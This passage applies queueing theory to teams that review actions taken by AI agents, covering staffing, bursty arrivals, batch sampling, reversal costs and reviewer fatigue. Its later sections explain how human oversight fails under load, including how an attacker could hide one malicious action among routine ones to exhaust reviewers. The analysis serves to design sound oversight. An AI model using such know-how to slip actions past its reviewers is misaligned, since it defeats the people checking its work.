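If four teams of ten reviewers each receive 95 actions an hour, have a 15-minute window to review each action, and drop those that expire, each team misses 1.5% of its actions. If all 40 reviewers share one queue, they miss 0.02%, because no reviewer sits idle while another team has actions waiting. Even with 38 reviewers, which leaves no spare capacity, the shared queue would miss only 1.0%.

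Zeltyn and Mandelbaum show that when m equal teams merge, the combined team needs √m times one team's buffer, instead of m times, to keep the same share of customers waiting. The average wait also falls by a factor of √m. Under the other two rules, which set staff a fixed share above or below R, merging does not reduce the number of agents. A large centre permanently staffed 10% below R still loses 10% of its callers.

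Real organisations often share only part of their queue. The US bank first sent each call to one site and offered it to the others only if nobody answered within a set time, about ten seconds for the most common type of call. Agents at one site could therefore be free while callers waited for agents at another. In a review queue with a 15-minute window, a delay of a few seconds before sharing would do little harm.

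Specialist skills divide a team in the same way. If five of the ten reviewers can check only payments and five only file deletions, and each kind arrives at 47.5 an hour, the team misses 4.2% of 15-minute deadlines, compared with 1.5% if every reviewer can check both.

A long window removes this penalty as long as both groups have enough capacity, but a shift in the mix of work can overload one of them. With 55 payments and 40 deletions an hour, the payment reviewers have a load of 1.1 and eventually miss the deadline for 9% of payments, while the five deletion reviewers could handle ten more actions an hour. If one deletion reviewer learned to check payments and spent a little over half their time on them, both groups could keep up.

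Reviewers also differ in speed. Qin (2018), in *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty*, finds that if new work goes to whoever has been idle longest, a wider spread of speeds increases the share of customers who give up waiting. If it goes to the fastest idle server, a wider spread can reduce that share, but faster servers then get less rest. The choice between these rules matters only when several reviewers are free, so it matters little to a team with a standing backlog.

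### Uncertain arrival rates

The discussion so far assumes that the manager knows the arrival rate. If a forecast is typically off by a fraction v, the offered load R may be off by about vR, while random arrivals change the number of busy reviewers by about √R. Forecast error is the larger effect when v is above 1/√R, which is 32% for an offered load of 10 and 5% for 400. In *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) find that the usual square-root reasoning fails when forecast error is the larger effect, but that a simple rule from inventory planning is surprisingly accurate.

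This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing the demand. For a review team, it means adding capacity until

chance that arrivals exceed capacity = cost of one more review ÷ harm from one expired action.

Suppose a manager has to fix the staffing for a whole quarter. The forecast is 100 actions an hour with a standard deviation of 15, and the true rate stays constant throughout the quarter. A reviewer costs €50 an hour, or €5 a review, and each action that expires unreviewed does €50 of expected harm. Because a review costs 10% of that harm, capacity should exceed the arrival rate with 90% probability. If forecast errors are normally distributed, that requires about 119 reviews an hour, or 12 reviewers.

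With ten reviewers and a 24-hour window, the team would miss 0.04% of deadlines if the arrival rate were known to be exactly 100. With the uncertain forecast, it would miss 6% on average in the long run, almost all in quarters with more arrivals than expected. Twelve reviewers would reduce that average to 0.6%.

The newsvendor rule suits errors that last much longer than the window. If the rate changes independently from one day to the next, a 24-hour window lets quiet days make up for busy ones, and the team needs a smaller buffer. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) covers cases between ordinary randomness and a lasting error. In its model, the correlation between arrivals at different times fades as the times get further apart. The variance of arrivals grows as the arrival rate to the power 1 + α, so the buffer grows as the rate to the power (1 + α)/2. With α = 0 this is the square-root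 rule, and as α approaches 1 the buffer becomes a fixed share of the load. Data from New York City's 311 call centre gave α = 0.21, at which ten times as many arrivals would require four times the buffer, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root rule.

Merging teams also reduces forecast error if the teams' errors are independent. Four separate teams with the forecast above need 12 reviewers each, or 48 in total. A single team with 400 expected arrivals an hour needs only 44, because the standard deviation is 30 instead of 60. Merging doesn't reduce the number of reviewers needed if all four forecasts can be wrong for the same reason, such as an update to the software whose actions the teams review.

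Separate teams are also less likely to all meet their targets at once. With 12 reviewers per team, each team has about a 9% chance of being short for the quarter, so there is a 32% chance that at least one is short. Reducing that chance to below 10% takes 13 reviewers per team. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (Zan, Hasenbein and Morton, 2013) analyses such joint targets for teams that each handle their own kind of work. *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models* (Harrison and Zeevi, 2004) extends the newsvendor rule to several pools of agents and kinds of calls, weighing staff costs against the cost of callers who give up.

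An organisation can also hire outside reviewers for the excess. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) proposes choosing the number of in-house staff as if forecast uncertainty were about as large as ordinary randomness, and sending calls to an outside provider once the system passes a threshold. A 24-hour window makes this easier because outside reviewers do not have to be available immediately. In the earlier example of 150 actions an hour, a provider that starts 40 hours into the overload and takes on 50 actions an hour can prevent any actions from expiring.

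### How soon growth uses up the buffer

Growth works against the savings of a large team. By Naito's formula for the time until overload, a buffer of β√R under arrivals that double every year lasts

ln(1 + β/√R) ÷ ln 2 years.

With β = 1, a team with an offered load of 9 has 12 reviewers, and growth uses up its buffer of 3 in five months. A team with an offered load of 900 has 930 reviewers, but its buffer of 30 lasts only 17 days because it is just 3% of the load. The square-root rule is efficient for a large team with steady arrivals, but a growing team needs a buffer proportional to its size.

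The buffer has to last until new reviewers can start work. If hiring and training take three months, arrivals that double every year grow by 19% in that time. The manager of the ten reviewers would have to start hiring when arrivals reach 84 an hour, while the team still has 16% of its capacity free.

A long window delays the first expiry, because arrivals exceed capacity by only a little at first and the wait grows slowly. With annual doubling and a 24-hour window, the first action to expire is one taken about 32 days after the load passes 1. The load is then only 1.06, but the backlog is already a full day's work for the team. New reviewers who start at that point have to clear the backlog as well as keep up with the growth.

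## Bursts of actions and repeated errors

Most of the calculations so far assume that actions arrive independently. But software often takes many actions at once, and one large burst can overwhelm reviewers who have little to do for the rest of the week. Actions that arrive together also tend to share a cause, so if one is wrong, others may be wrong in the same way.

### Why automated actions arrive together

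A scheduled job may change thousands of records at midnight. A price change or a server failure may trigger many agents at once. An agent may also split a task and hand the parts to other agents, which then act at almost the same time.

In a laboratory test with 500 runs of each arrangement, Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the effect of splitting a task among agents. When the agents took turns, their calls to the language model came 4.8 seconds apart on average, and no gap was shorter than 50 milliseconds. When one agent proposed a solution and the others all assessed it at once, the average gap was 4.9 seconds, but 55% of the gaps were shorter than 50 milliseconds. The bursts therefore could not be detected from the average rate, which was almost the same in both arrangements. In neither arrangement did the gaps fit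 the exponential distribution of a Poisson process.

Bursts may be less extreme in production systems. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from a large commercial agent platform. Only 0.225% of pairs of requests that branched from the same step overlapped in time, and automated tasks started more evenly through the day than those started by users. But near-simultaneous arrivals are almost as bad for a review queue as simultaneous ones. In automated loops, the median time between requests was 8.3 seconds, so ten requests could arrive in little more than a minute, while a reviewer needs six minutes for one action. Requests were also concentrated, with 5% of sessions producing 56% of them. Both studies counted model calls, many of which lead to no action that needs review, so neither measures the size of the bursts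 that reviewers face.

### Measuring burstiness

To measure burstiness, a team can divide its log into intervals of equal length, count the actions in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. Whitt and You (2020), in *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion*, call this ratio the index of dispersion for counts:

I(t) = variance of the number of arrivals in t hours ÷ mean number of arrivals in t hours.

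For a Poisson process, the index is 1 at every t. If actions arrive in groups of exactly five and the groups form a Poisson process, the index is 5.

Uneven timing between groups raises the index further. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) tests AI servers with jobs of six requests each. The standard deviation of the gaps between jobs is 1.5 times their mean, which the paper describes as matching the burstiness of production traffic. Over long intervals, the index for requests is 6 × 1.5², or 13.5. If each request were an action needing review and an average of 95 arrived per hour, the hourly count would have a standard deviation of roughly 36, compared with 10 for a Poisson process.

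Another common measure is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, c_a², which is the variance of the gaps divided by the square of their mean. It is also 1 for a Poisson process. Gaps are harder to model when several arrivals share a timestamp. *FineServe* (2026), a study of requests to language models, found that a standard model of gaps failed to represent such clusters and modeled counts instead.

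### Kingman's approximation

The British mathematician John Kingman found a simple approximation in the early 1960s for the mean wait in a busy queue with one server:

mean wait ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(c_a² + c_s²)/2] × mean review time,

where c_s² is the squared coefficient of variation of the review times. The first factor contains the load, and the second contains the variability of arrivals and reviews. With exponential review times, c_s² is 1. If c_a² rises from 1 to 9, the second factor rises from (1 + 1)/2 = 1 to (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the mean wait becomes about five times as long. The team has the same number of actions to review and the same capacity.

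Even moderate bursts can produce c_a² = 9. For example, this happens if each action has an 80% chance of being followed immediately by another, and is otherwise followed by a random pause averaging about three minutes. Actions then arrive at 95 an hour, in groups that average five.

We can apply the formula to the ten reviewers by treating them as one reviewer who takes 0.6 minutes per action. At a load of 0.95, the estimated mean wait is 19 × 1 × 0.6 = 11.4 minutes for Poisson arrivals and 57 minutes for the groups. The exact figures for ten reviewers are 9.9 and 56 minutes.

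*On Queues in Heavy Traffic* (Kingman, 1962) also proves that the wait is approximately exponential when the load is close to 1. The share of actions that wait longer than τ is therefore about e^(−τ/mean wait). For a mean wait of 57 minutes and a 15-minute window, this gives 77%, while the exact share is 73%.

The following table gives exact shares of actions that miss a 15-minute window:

| Arrivals per hour | Pattern | Expired kept | Expired dropped |
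|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Poisson | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| 80 | Groups averaging five | 28% | 7.2% |
| 95 | Poisson | 24% | 1.5% |
| 95 | Groups averaging five | 73% | 12% |

Dropping expired actions still helps when actions arrive in groups, but much less than with Poisson arrivals. A lower load also helps less. A team that drops expired actions misses more deadlines at a load of 0.8 with grouped arrivals than at a load of 0.95 with Poisson arrivals.

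Bursty arrivals can lengthen response times with little change in throughput. *EAServe* (2026) reports a test of an AI server in which the squared variation of the gaps between arrivals rose from 1 to 4. The server completed only 3% fewer requests, but its 99th-percentile response time rose by 62%, from 10.2 to 16.5 seconds. More regular arrivals, with a squared variation of 0.25, left throughput unchanged and cut the 99th-percentile response time by 35%.

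### Busy spells and chain reactions

The factor of five assumes that each gap is independent of the previous one. If every group contains exactly five actions, c_a² is still 9, but four zero gaps always precede a long one. The wait is then only about three times as long as with Poisson arrivals, because group sizes no longer vary. For a team close to capacity, Kingman's formula gives the right answer in both cases if the index of dispersion over long intervals replaces c_a². This index is 9 for groups of random size and 5 for groups of exactly five.

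Dependence between gaps can also lengthen the wait. In a switching model, arrivals follow a Poisson process whose rate alternates at random between a quiet and a busy level. If both states last equally long on average, the long-run index is

I = 1 + d²s/λ,

where d is half the difference between the two rates and s is the average length of a stay in either state. *Characterizing the Impact of the Workload on the Value of Dynamic Resizing* (2012) uses a similar two-state model for data centres and adjusts the burstiness by changing how long the states last.

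Suppose the rate alternates between 45 and 145 actions an hour, with the usual average of 95. If each state lasts a minute on average, the index is 1.4, and a team that uses dropping with a 15-minute window misses about 2% of actions. If each state lasts ten hours on average, the index is 264. The backlog then grows by 45 actions an hour throughout a busy spell, and the team misses about 22% of actions by the fluid approximation. With a 24-hour window, it would miss only about 2.4%, because most busy spells end before the backlog reaches a full day's work.

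In a Hawkes process, each arrival makes further arrivals more likely for a while. *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (Daw and Pender, 2017) defines the process by a base arrival rate λ*, a jump α in the rate at every arrival, and a rate β at which that increase fades. Each arrival directly causes m = α/β others on average. If m is below 1, the long-run arrival rate is λ*/(1 − m), and by the paper's variance formula the long-run index of dispersion is 1/(1 − m)².

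If each action causes two-thirds of another on average (m = 2/3), a spontaneous action starts a chain that averages three actions, including itself. The index is 9, three times the average chain length, because most chains stop at once and a few run long. At m = 0.9, chains average ten actions and the index is 100. A small increase in how readily agents set off one another can therefore make bursts much larger.

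Analysts have no simple formula for the wait when Hawkes arrivals queue for a limited number of servers. Chen and Hong (2023), in *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals*, used simulation to find the service capacity that best balanced its cost against the backlog. They then shuffled the gaps between arrivals, which kept every gap but destroyed the chains, and repeated the calculation. The original arrivals required 5.6% more capacity than the shuffled ones at m = 0.5 and 36% more at m = 0.9. A manager who looks only at the distribution of gaps would miss the burstiness that comes from the chains.

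The effect of a given burst pattern also depends on the load. Whitt and You show that a lightly loaded single server responds to variation over short intervals, while one close to capacity responds to variation over long ones. A team should therefore calculate the index for several interval lengths, from minutes to days.

### Exact results with a fixed deadline

Kingman's formula does not allow for dropping. In *MAP/M/c queue with constant impatient time*, Choi, Kim and Zhu (2004) exactly solved a queue in which customers leave if they are still waiting after a fixed time, which is the same for everyone. Their solution applies to Markovian arrivals, a broad class in which a hidden state changes at random and determines the arrival rate. The switching model belongs to this class.

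Choi and colleagues track the offered wait, which they call the virtual waiting time. It falls steadily as reviewers work and jumps at each arrival, unless the arriving action is bound to expire. The offered wait and the hidden state are together enough to predict the queue's future, so Choi and colleagues can calculate the offered wait's long-run distribution, and then the share of customers lost, the distribution of waits and the mean queue length. The same method gives the exact figures for dropping in the table above. The algorithm for large teams by He and colleagues also builds on this method, although it assumes Poisson arrivals.

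### One batch a week

Long-run averages are least informative when bursts are large and rare. Suppose that once a week software takes 500 actions at the same time, and that it takes no others. The ten reviewers are available around the clock and can review 100 actions an hour, and the usable window is two hours.

The team could review all 500 actions in five hours, which is 3% of the 168 hours in a week, so the team's load is 0.03. But the reviewers start only about 200 reviews within the usable window, and the other actions, about 300 or 60%, expire.

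Kingman's approximation fails badly here because it is meant for queues near full load. The gaps between arrivals consist of 499 zeros and one week, so c_a² is 499, and the formula gives a mean wait of less than five minutes. The true mean is two and a half hours if the team reviews everything. The index of dispersion can also mislead if the counting interval is wrong. Hourly counts give an index of 497, but weekly counts are always 500, so their variance and index are both zero.

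A batch can also distort the overall coverage figure. Suppose another 20 actions an hour arrive steadily, or 3,360 a week, and the team drops expired actions. The reviewers reach all the steady actions and 200 from the batch, so coverage is 3,560 out of 3,860, or 92%. If all the errors are in the batch, the team reaches only 40% of them in time. (Without dropping, about 75 of the steady actions would also miss their window.)

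### A guarantee for the worst case

Network calculus, which engineers developed to bound delays in data networks, replaces probabilities with a limit on arrivals. Suppose no interval of t hours ever brings more than b + rt actions. Here b is the largest burst and r is the sustained rate. If reviewers work at a steady capacity C that is at least r, then in first-come order

longest wait ≤ b/C.

The proof takes three steps.

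1. Consider any moment when actions are waiting, and suppose the backlog began to build t hours earlier.
2. At most b + rt actions have arrived since then, and the reviewers have completed Ct reviews.
3. The backlog is therefore at most b + (r − C)t, which is no more than b because r does not exceed C. In first-come order, a new action waits until the reviewers have worked through that backlog, which takes at most b/C hours.

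Every action is covered if b/C ≤ τ. For the weekly batch, b/C is 500/100 = 5 hours, which exceeds the two-hour window. The team could guarantee full coverage for batches of up to 200, or for all 500 with 25 reviewers.

If reviewers start up to D hours after a burst arrives, for example because someone has to call them in, the condition becomes

D + b/C ≤ τ.

With a half-hour delay, ten reviewers can guarantee coverage of a batch of only 150 actions. Covering 500 would take 34 reviewers instead of 25.

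The guarantee requires a capacity that the team can reliably meet. Ten reviewers average 200 reviews in two hours but sometimes complete fewer. Using C = 80 reviews per hour would be safer, since the team would complete at least 160 in more than 99% of two-hour periods.

A manager can estimate b from a past log by choosing r and running the backlog recursion with r in place of capacity. The largest resulting backlog is the smallest b that fits the log. A future burst could still be larger unless the organisation enforces the limit on its agents.

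When several agents feed one queue, their limits add up. Ten agents that may each take 50 actions at once and nine an hour after that have a combined b of 500 and r of 90. If the agents act independently, they will rarely all use their full allowance at the same moment, so staffing for the worst case would be wasteful. But the worst case may happen every time a trigger occurs that all the agents respond to.

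### Errors that repeat across a batch

The team may not need to review every action if a fault repeats across a batch. If a fault affects a share p of the actions, the chance that n randomly chosen actions include at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 5% and n = 59, the probability that the sample includes at least one faulty action is 95%. The formula assumes a very large batch. In a batch of 500 with 25 faulty actions, the probability for the same sample size is 96%.

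The ten reviewers need about 35 minutes for 59 reviews, so most of the two-hour window remains. If they stop at the first error, they finish after about 19 reviews, or 12 minutes, on average. The organisation can then reverse the whole batch. Reviewing the actions one by one would reach only about 10 of the 25 faulty ones in time, while sampling and then reversing the whole batch would undo all 25 in 96% of such batches.

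These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. With a catch rate of 0.80, reviewers would notice a fault that affects 5% of actions in only 4% of the actions they review, and the required sample rises from 59 to 74.

The sample also has to be random. If software processes customers by country, the first 59 actions may all come from a country where the fault doesn't occur. If the team knows the groups in advance, it can sample each one separately.

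With one faulty action found in 59, the true share of faulty actions could be from 0.04% to 9%, with 95% confidence. Because this range is so wide, the reviewers should look for the cause before reversing everything. If every faulty payment used an outdated exchange rate, for example, software can search for that rate and reverse only the affected payments. If the cause remains unclear, the team still has time for about 140 more reviews to narrow the estimate.

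### Errors that a sample misses

A small sample is likely to miss rare errors. To have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects five of the 500 actions, the team would have to review 225, which takes longer than the two-hour window. If only one action is wrong, a sample of 59 finds it 12% of the time. Even if a sample of 59 is clean, the batch could still contain 20 or more errors.

If a batch contains 25 mistakes, each with a different cause, a sample of the batch will probably include one of them, but correcting its cause won't fix the other 24. The team can then reverse the whole batch or review as many actions as time allows.

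Some errors depend on context that a reviewer of a single action doesn't see. A refund may look correct but be wrong because another department has already paid the customer. Five hundred purchases may each be reasonable but together exceed the budget. To catch the overspending, the team would need to check the total rather than review a larger sample of individual purchases.

Someone may also place an error deliberately. *Queue & AI* warns that attackers who learn which cases receive little scrutiny can concentrate on them, and suggests making inspection partly unpredictable. Random sampling prevents an attacker from knowing which actions reviewers will choose, but it offers little protection against one very harmful action among 499 harmless ones. The team should therefore individually review actions that could do severe damage, whatever the sample shows.

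### The cost of reversing sound actions

Reversing a batch with 25 errors also undoes 475 correct actions. Write H for the harm that reversing one faulty action prevents, and G for the cost of undoing and later repeating one sound action. Reversing everything is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)G, which means

p > G ÷ (G + H).

If H is €200 and G is €5, the threshold is 2.4%. At a fault rate of 5%, reversing the whole batch prevents €5,000 of harm and costs €2,375. At 1%, it prevents €1,000 and costs €2,475, so the organisation would do better to leave the batch in place and look for the five errors.

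G can rise quickly after the batch runs. Customers may already have spent their refunds, and a bulk reversal could erase colleagues' later work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment, but hundreds of times. A bulk reversal therefore does less damage if the errors are detected early.

The organisation also needs a fast way to reverse actions. Ten people taking four minutes per action would need more than three hours to reverse 500 by hand, which could take them past the deadline. Software could do it in seconds, but the reversals would also be a batch of automated actions, and a fault in them could damage the sound actions along with the faulty ones. The team should therefore test the reversal on a few actions first and check a random sample afterwards.

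## Reviewers who speed up or tire as the backlog grows

The calculations so far assume that a review takes six minutes on average and catches 80% of errors, however many actions are waiting. Reviewers who face a long backlog may work faster, skip actions that look safe, or get tired. Working faster lets a team review more actions before the reversal deadline but usually lowers the catch rate, so the team can end up undoing fewer errors.

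### Halving the review time

Suppose 150 actions an hour reach the ten reviewers, the usable window is 24 hours, and the team drops expired actions. At six minutes a review, coverage is 67%, and with a reversal rate of 0.95 the team undoes 507 of every 1,000 errors. If reviewers spend only three minutes per action, their capacity doubles to 200 an hour and coverage rises to 100%. But if they then catch only half the errors, the team undoes 475 of every 1,000 (1,000 × 0.50 × 0.95).

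Halving the review time pays off only if the new catch rate is above

old catch rate × old coverage ÷ new coverage,

which here is 0.80 × 0.67 = 0.53. The break-even rate depends on how overloaded the team was to begin with:

| Arrivals per hour | Coverage at six minutes | Coverage at three minutes | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 125 | 80% | 100% | 0.64 |
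| 150 | 67% | 100% | 0.53 |
| 200 | 50% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 400 | 25% | 50% | 0.40 |

Hurrying doesn't help a team that already reaches every action, but a badly overloaded team can lose up to half its catch rate before hurrying stops being worthwhile.

At three minutes a review, the team starts most reviews almost at once instead of near the end of the window, when reversals are more likely to fail. If only 80% of those late reversals work, the break-even rate for 150 arrivals falls from 0.53 to 0.45. The break-even rate can also be lower for a team that keeps expired actions in its queue. That team undoes no errors in lasting overload, so almost any speed-up helps.

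### When the pace follows the backlog

Reviewers may adjust their pace gradually. Suppose a review takes six minutes when the queue is empty and 18 seconds less for every 100 actions waiting, so that it takes three minutes when 1,000 are waiting. With 150 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows to about 667 actions, where a review takes four minutes, and stays there. A new action then waits about 4.4 hours.

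If reviewers catch 65% of errors in four-minute reviews, the team undoes about 618 of every 1,000 errors, more than with three-minute or six-minute reviews. But reviewers now miss 35% of errors, up from 20%. The usual measures don't show this, because the backlog is stable and no action expires. The team would notice only if it planted known errors or audited finished reviews.

Reviewers can also slow down under pressure, for example because people keep interrupting them to ask about delayed cases. Suppose a review takes six minutes while fewer than 200 actions are waiting and seven minutes otherwise. At 90 arrivals an hour, the load is 0.9 with a short queue and 1.05 with a long one. Once a burst pushes the backlog well past 200, it tends to keep growing even after arrivals return to normal. A few hours of outside help could bring the team back to its faster pace for good.

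### How long to look at each action

*Queue & AI*, by Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo, derives how much time a reviewer should spend on each item when other work is waiting. It models people who check AI-written drafts, but the reasoning also applies to reviewing actions.

It starts with the probability that an error is still present after r hours of review:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr).

Here p₀ is the chance that an unchecked item contains an error, p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of review would find, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. If p∞ is zero and κ is 16 per hour, a reviewer catches 80% of errors in six minutes, 66% in four and 55% in three. Halving the time from six minutes to three therefore lowers the catch rate by less than half. With 150 arrivals an hour, 55% is just above break-even. If reviewers need the first minute to read the context and still catch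 80% in six minutes, they would catch only 47% in three, and halving the time would do harm.

The reviewer first glances at the item and estimates the probability π that it is wrong. An hour of review has a congestion cost θ, because it delays everything else in the queue, and an escaped error costs K. With p∞ equal to zero, the best review time minimises

θr + Kπe^(−κr).

The first term grows with review time and the second shrinks. The reviewer should stop when another moment of checking costs as much as it saves, which is when θ = κKπe^(−κr). Solving for r gives

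r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ),

or no review at all if this is negative. Review is therefore worthwhile only if π exceeds the threshold

π* = θ/(κK).

Suppose K is €500, κ is 16 per hour and reviewer time costs €80 an hour. The threshold is then 1%, and an action with a 5% chance of being wrong should get six minutes of review, which catches 80% of errors. If congestion raises the cost of reviewer time to €160 an hour, the threshold rises to 2% and the same action should get only 3.4 minutes, which catches 60%. At €400 an hour or more, the action should get no review.

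Such cuts can be the right response to overload. Suppose half of the 150 actions an hour have a 5% chance of being wrong and half have a 1% chance. The ten reviewers have 600 minutes, or four minutes per action. They catch 53% of errors if they review a random two-thirds of the actions for six minutes each, and 66% if they spend four minutes on every action. If they follow the rule for r, they spend about seven minutes on each riskier action and one minute on each safer one, and catch 74%. This gain depends on reviewers judging the risk correctly at a glance.

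### When risky items become more common

Bartolucci and Vivo define the congestion cost θ as the extra waiting cost that arises when the average item takes slightly more human time. It varies with the load. Longer reviews raise the load, a higher load makes reviewer time more valuable, and that shortens reviews. Solving the model means finding the value of θ at which review length, load and the value of reviewer time are consistent with one another.

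One calibration, with values chosen for illustration, compares two workplaces that differ only in how often risky drafts occur. Where risky drafts are more common, the load rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and the average wait from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. The cost of reviewer time triples, and the chance of error above which a draft is checked rises from about 0.11 to 0.33. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would get about 31 minutes of review in the first workplace and none in the second. At 50%, the review would shrink from 46 minutes to 13.

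Reviewers therefore let more doubtful drafts through when there are more of them, even though no one in the model is careless or tired. The equations can also have more than one solution, and Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one. A team that starts with a large backlog might settle at a higher threshold than a team that has the same work but starts with an empty queue.

### Errors that return as work

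A missed error may later lead to a complaint, an investigation or a repair. If the same team has to handle that work, faster reviews save less time than they seem to.

Suppose 10% of actions are wrong and each missed error later takes the team two hours to fix. If reviews take six minutes and catch 80% of errors, 2% of actions come back as rework, which adds 2.4 minutes per action, for a total of 8.4. If reviews take three minutes and catch 50%, 5% come back and add six minutes, for a total of nine, so halving the review time increases the workload. If only 5% of actions were wrong, halving the review time would reduce the total from 7.2 minutes to six, and capacity would rise by 20% instead of doubling. Because the rework arrives after the time is saved, the change looks better in its first weeks than it is.

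Even short repeat reviews matter near full capacity. If a share q of completed reviews, including repeats, leads to another review, the total arrival rate is λ/(1 − q). With 95 new actions an hour and q = 5%, the ten reviewers have to complete 95/0.95 = 100 reviews an hour, which is their full capacity.

### Why rare long cases lengthen the wait

Rework also makes the time per action less predictable. For a single server with Poisson arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait exactly:

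W = λE[S²] ÷ [2(1 − ρ)],

where S is the time a case takes and E[S²] is the average of its square. It agrees with Kingman's approximation when c_a² is 1. In first-come order, a new case waits for two things.

1. It may find another case in progress. Long cases occupy more of the day, so an arrival is more likely to land in one. The average remaining time, counted as zero when the server is free, is λE[S²]/2.
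2. By Little's law, λW cases are already waiting on average, and each takes E[S]. Together they add λW × E[S], or ρW.

So W = λE[S²]/2 + ρW, which rearranges to the formula.

The square gives rare long cases a lot of weight. If every case takes six minutes, an arrival that finds the server busy waits an average of three minutes for the current case to end. If nine cases in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 51, the mean is still six minutes, but the average wait for the current case to end rises to about 22 minutes.

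*Queue & AI* compares manual work that takes an hour per task with AI-assisted work that takes half an hour of review. In 15% of the assisted tasks, an error escapes and causes rework, which brings the mean to 0.85 hours. The squared coefficient of variation of task time rises from 0.10 to 1.25. When one task arrives every two hours, AI assistance raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42, even though the average task takes less human time. Above about 0.76 arrivals an hour, the lower mean outweighs the added variability, and AI assistance shortens the wait. At 0.9 an hour, the wait falls from five hours to just over three.

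The formula treats the whole team as one server. In a team of ten, a long case ties up only one reviewer, so long cases do less damage at moderate loads than the formula predicts.

### When AI help stabilizes an overloaded team

For AI assistance to relieve a team at all, the review time plus the expected rework must be less than the time for manual work:

r + p(r) × mean rework time < manual time.

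Enough of the work must also go through the AI route. If C is the team's working time per hour, τ_H the manual time per task and τ_A the total human time per AI-assisted task, the share of assisted tasks has to exceed

x_c = (λτ_H − C) ÷ [λ(τ_H − τ_A)].

The numerator is the excess work, and the denominator is what the team would save by using AI for every task.

Suppose ten reviewers receive 110 actions an hour, and AI assistance cuts the total human time per action from 6 minutes to 5.1. Without assistance, the reviewers have 660 minutes of work each hour and 600 minutes to do it. Using AI on every review would save 99 minutes, so at least 60/99, or 61%, of reviews need assistance for the team to keep up. At 120 actions an hour, the team would be overloaded even with AI assistance on every review.

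Estimates of the time saved have to subtract all the time spent on rework. If customers or another department deal with the missed errors, the team's own records make AI assistance look better than it is.

### A model of tired reviewers

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers respond to the queue but never lose their skill. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead assumes that reviewers get worse with every case they review, regardless of how many are waiting.

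Turan labelled 125 actions proposed by AI coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult cases. By these labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Software scored each action's risk, using a language model for the unclear ones, and sent every action that scored above a cutoff to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C actions. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

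| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for review is worse than sending about two-thirds, because harmless actions wear the reviewer out. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With C = 25 and a strict filter that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions are enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. With a filter that sends 26%, the attacker needs more than 100 routine actions to succeed at all.

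Turan points out that these modeling results follow directly from the assumed decline, and proposes a study of real reviewers to measure that decline. The model also has only one reviewer, who takes no breaks. Three reviewers with C = 50 could share the 125 actions, review about 42 each and miss nothing, so the advantage of sending fewer actions would disappear.

How much working faster adds to fatigue depends on whether reviewers tire with the number of reviews or with the hours worked. With C = 50 and Turan's decline, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each action does 80 in an eight-hour shift and misses about 12% of errors. At three minutes each, the same reviewer would do 160 and miss about 45%, even if the shorter reviews were just as thorough. If only hours matter, working faster would cause no extra fatigue.

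Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which trains software to divide cases between an AI system and a person. Its simulated experts improve at first and then decline. On images of colon tissue, their accuracy peaks at 90% to 100% within the first ten cases and then falls towards 60% to 70%. These curves are also assumptions, though their general shape comes from psychological research.

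### Evidence on fatigue

The largest field study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), analysed the mammograms of about 1.07 million women, read by 360 experts in England. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts' average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, but the share of cancers they detected did not change. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms.

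A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that in both countries readers became less willing to recall a woman as a session went on. In England this reduced only false alarms, but in Norway it may also have caused readers to miss some cancers.

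Laboratory results are less favourable. In two of the five sets of test readings described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, readers detected fewer abnormalities as the session went on. The decline was largest in the set with 100 chest scans and a time limit for each case. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, detection declined over time only when images came quickly. The English mammogram readers, by contrast, set their own pace and chose their own breaks. A review team with a large backlog and short deadlines has less control over its pace, so the mammogram results may be too optimistic for such a team.

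Workload and tiredness can also offset each other. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists through analysis of correction rates in emergency radiology reports*, senior radiologists corrected night-time reports slightly less often than daytime ones, but not significantly so. Night staff wrote 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day, and had 24 hours of rest before the shift, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of working at night from the effects of a lighter workload and scheduled rest.

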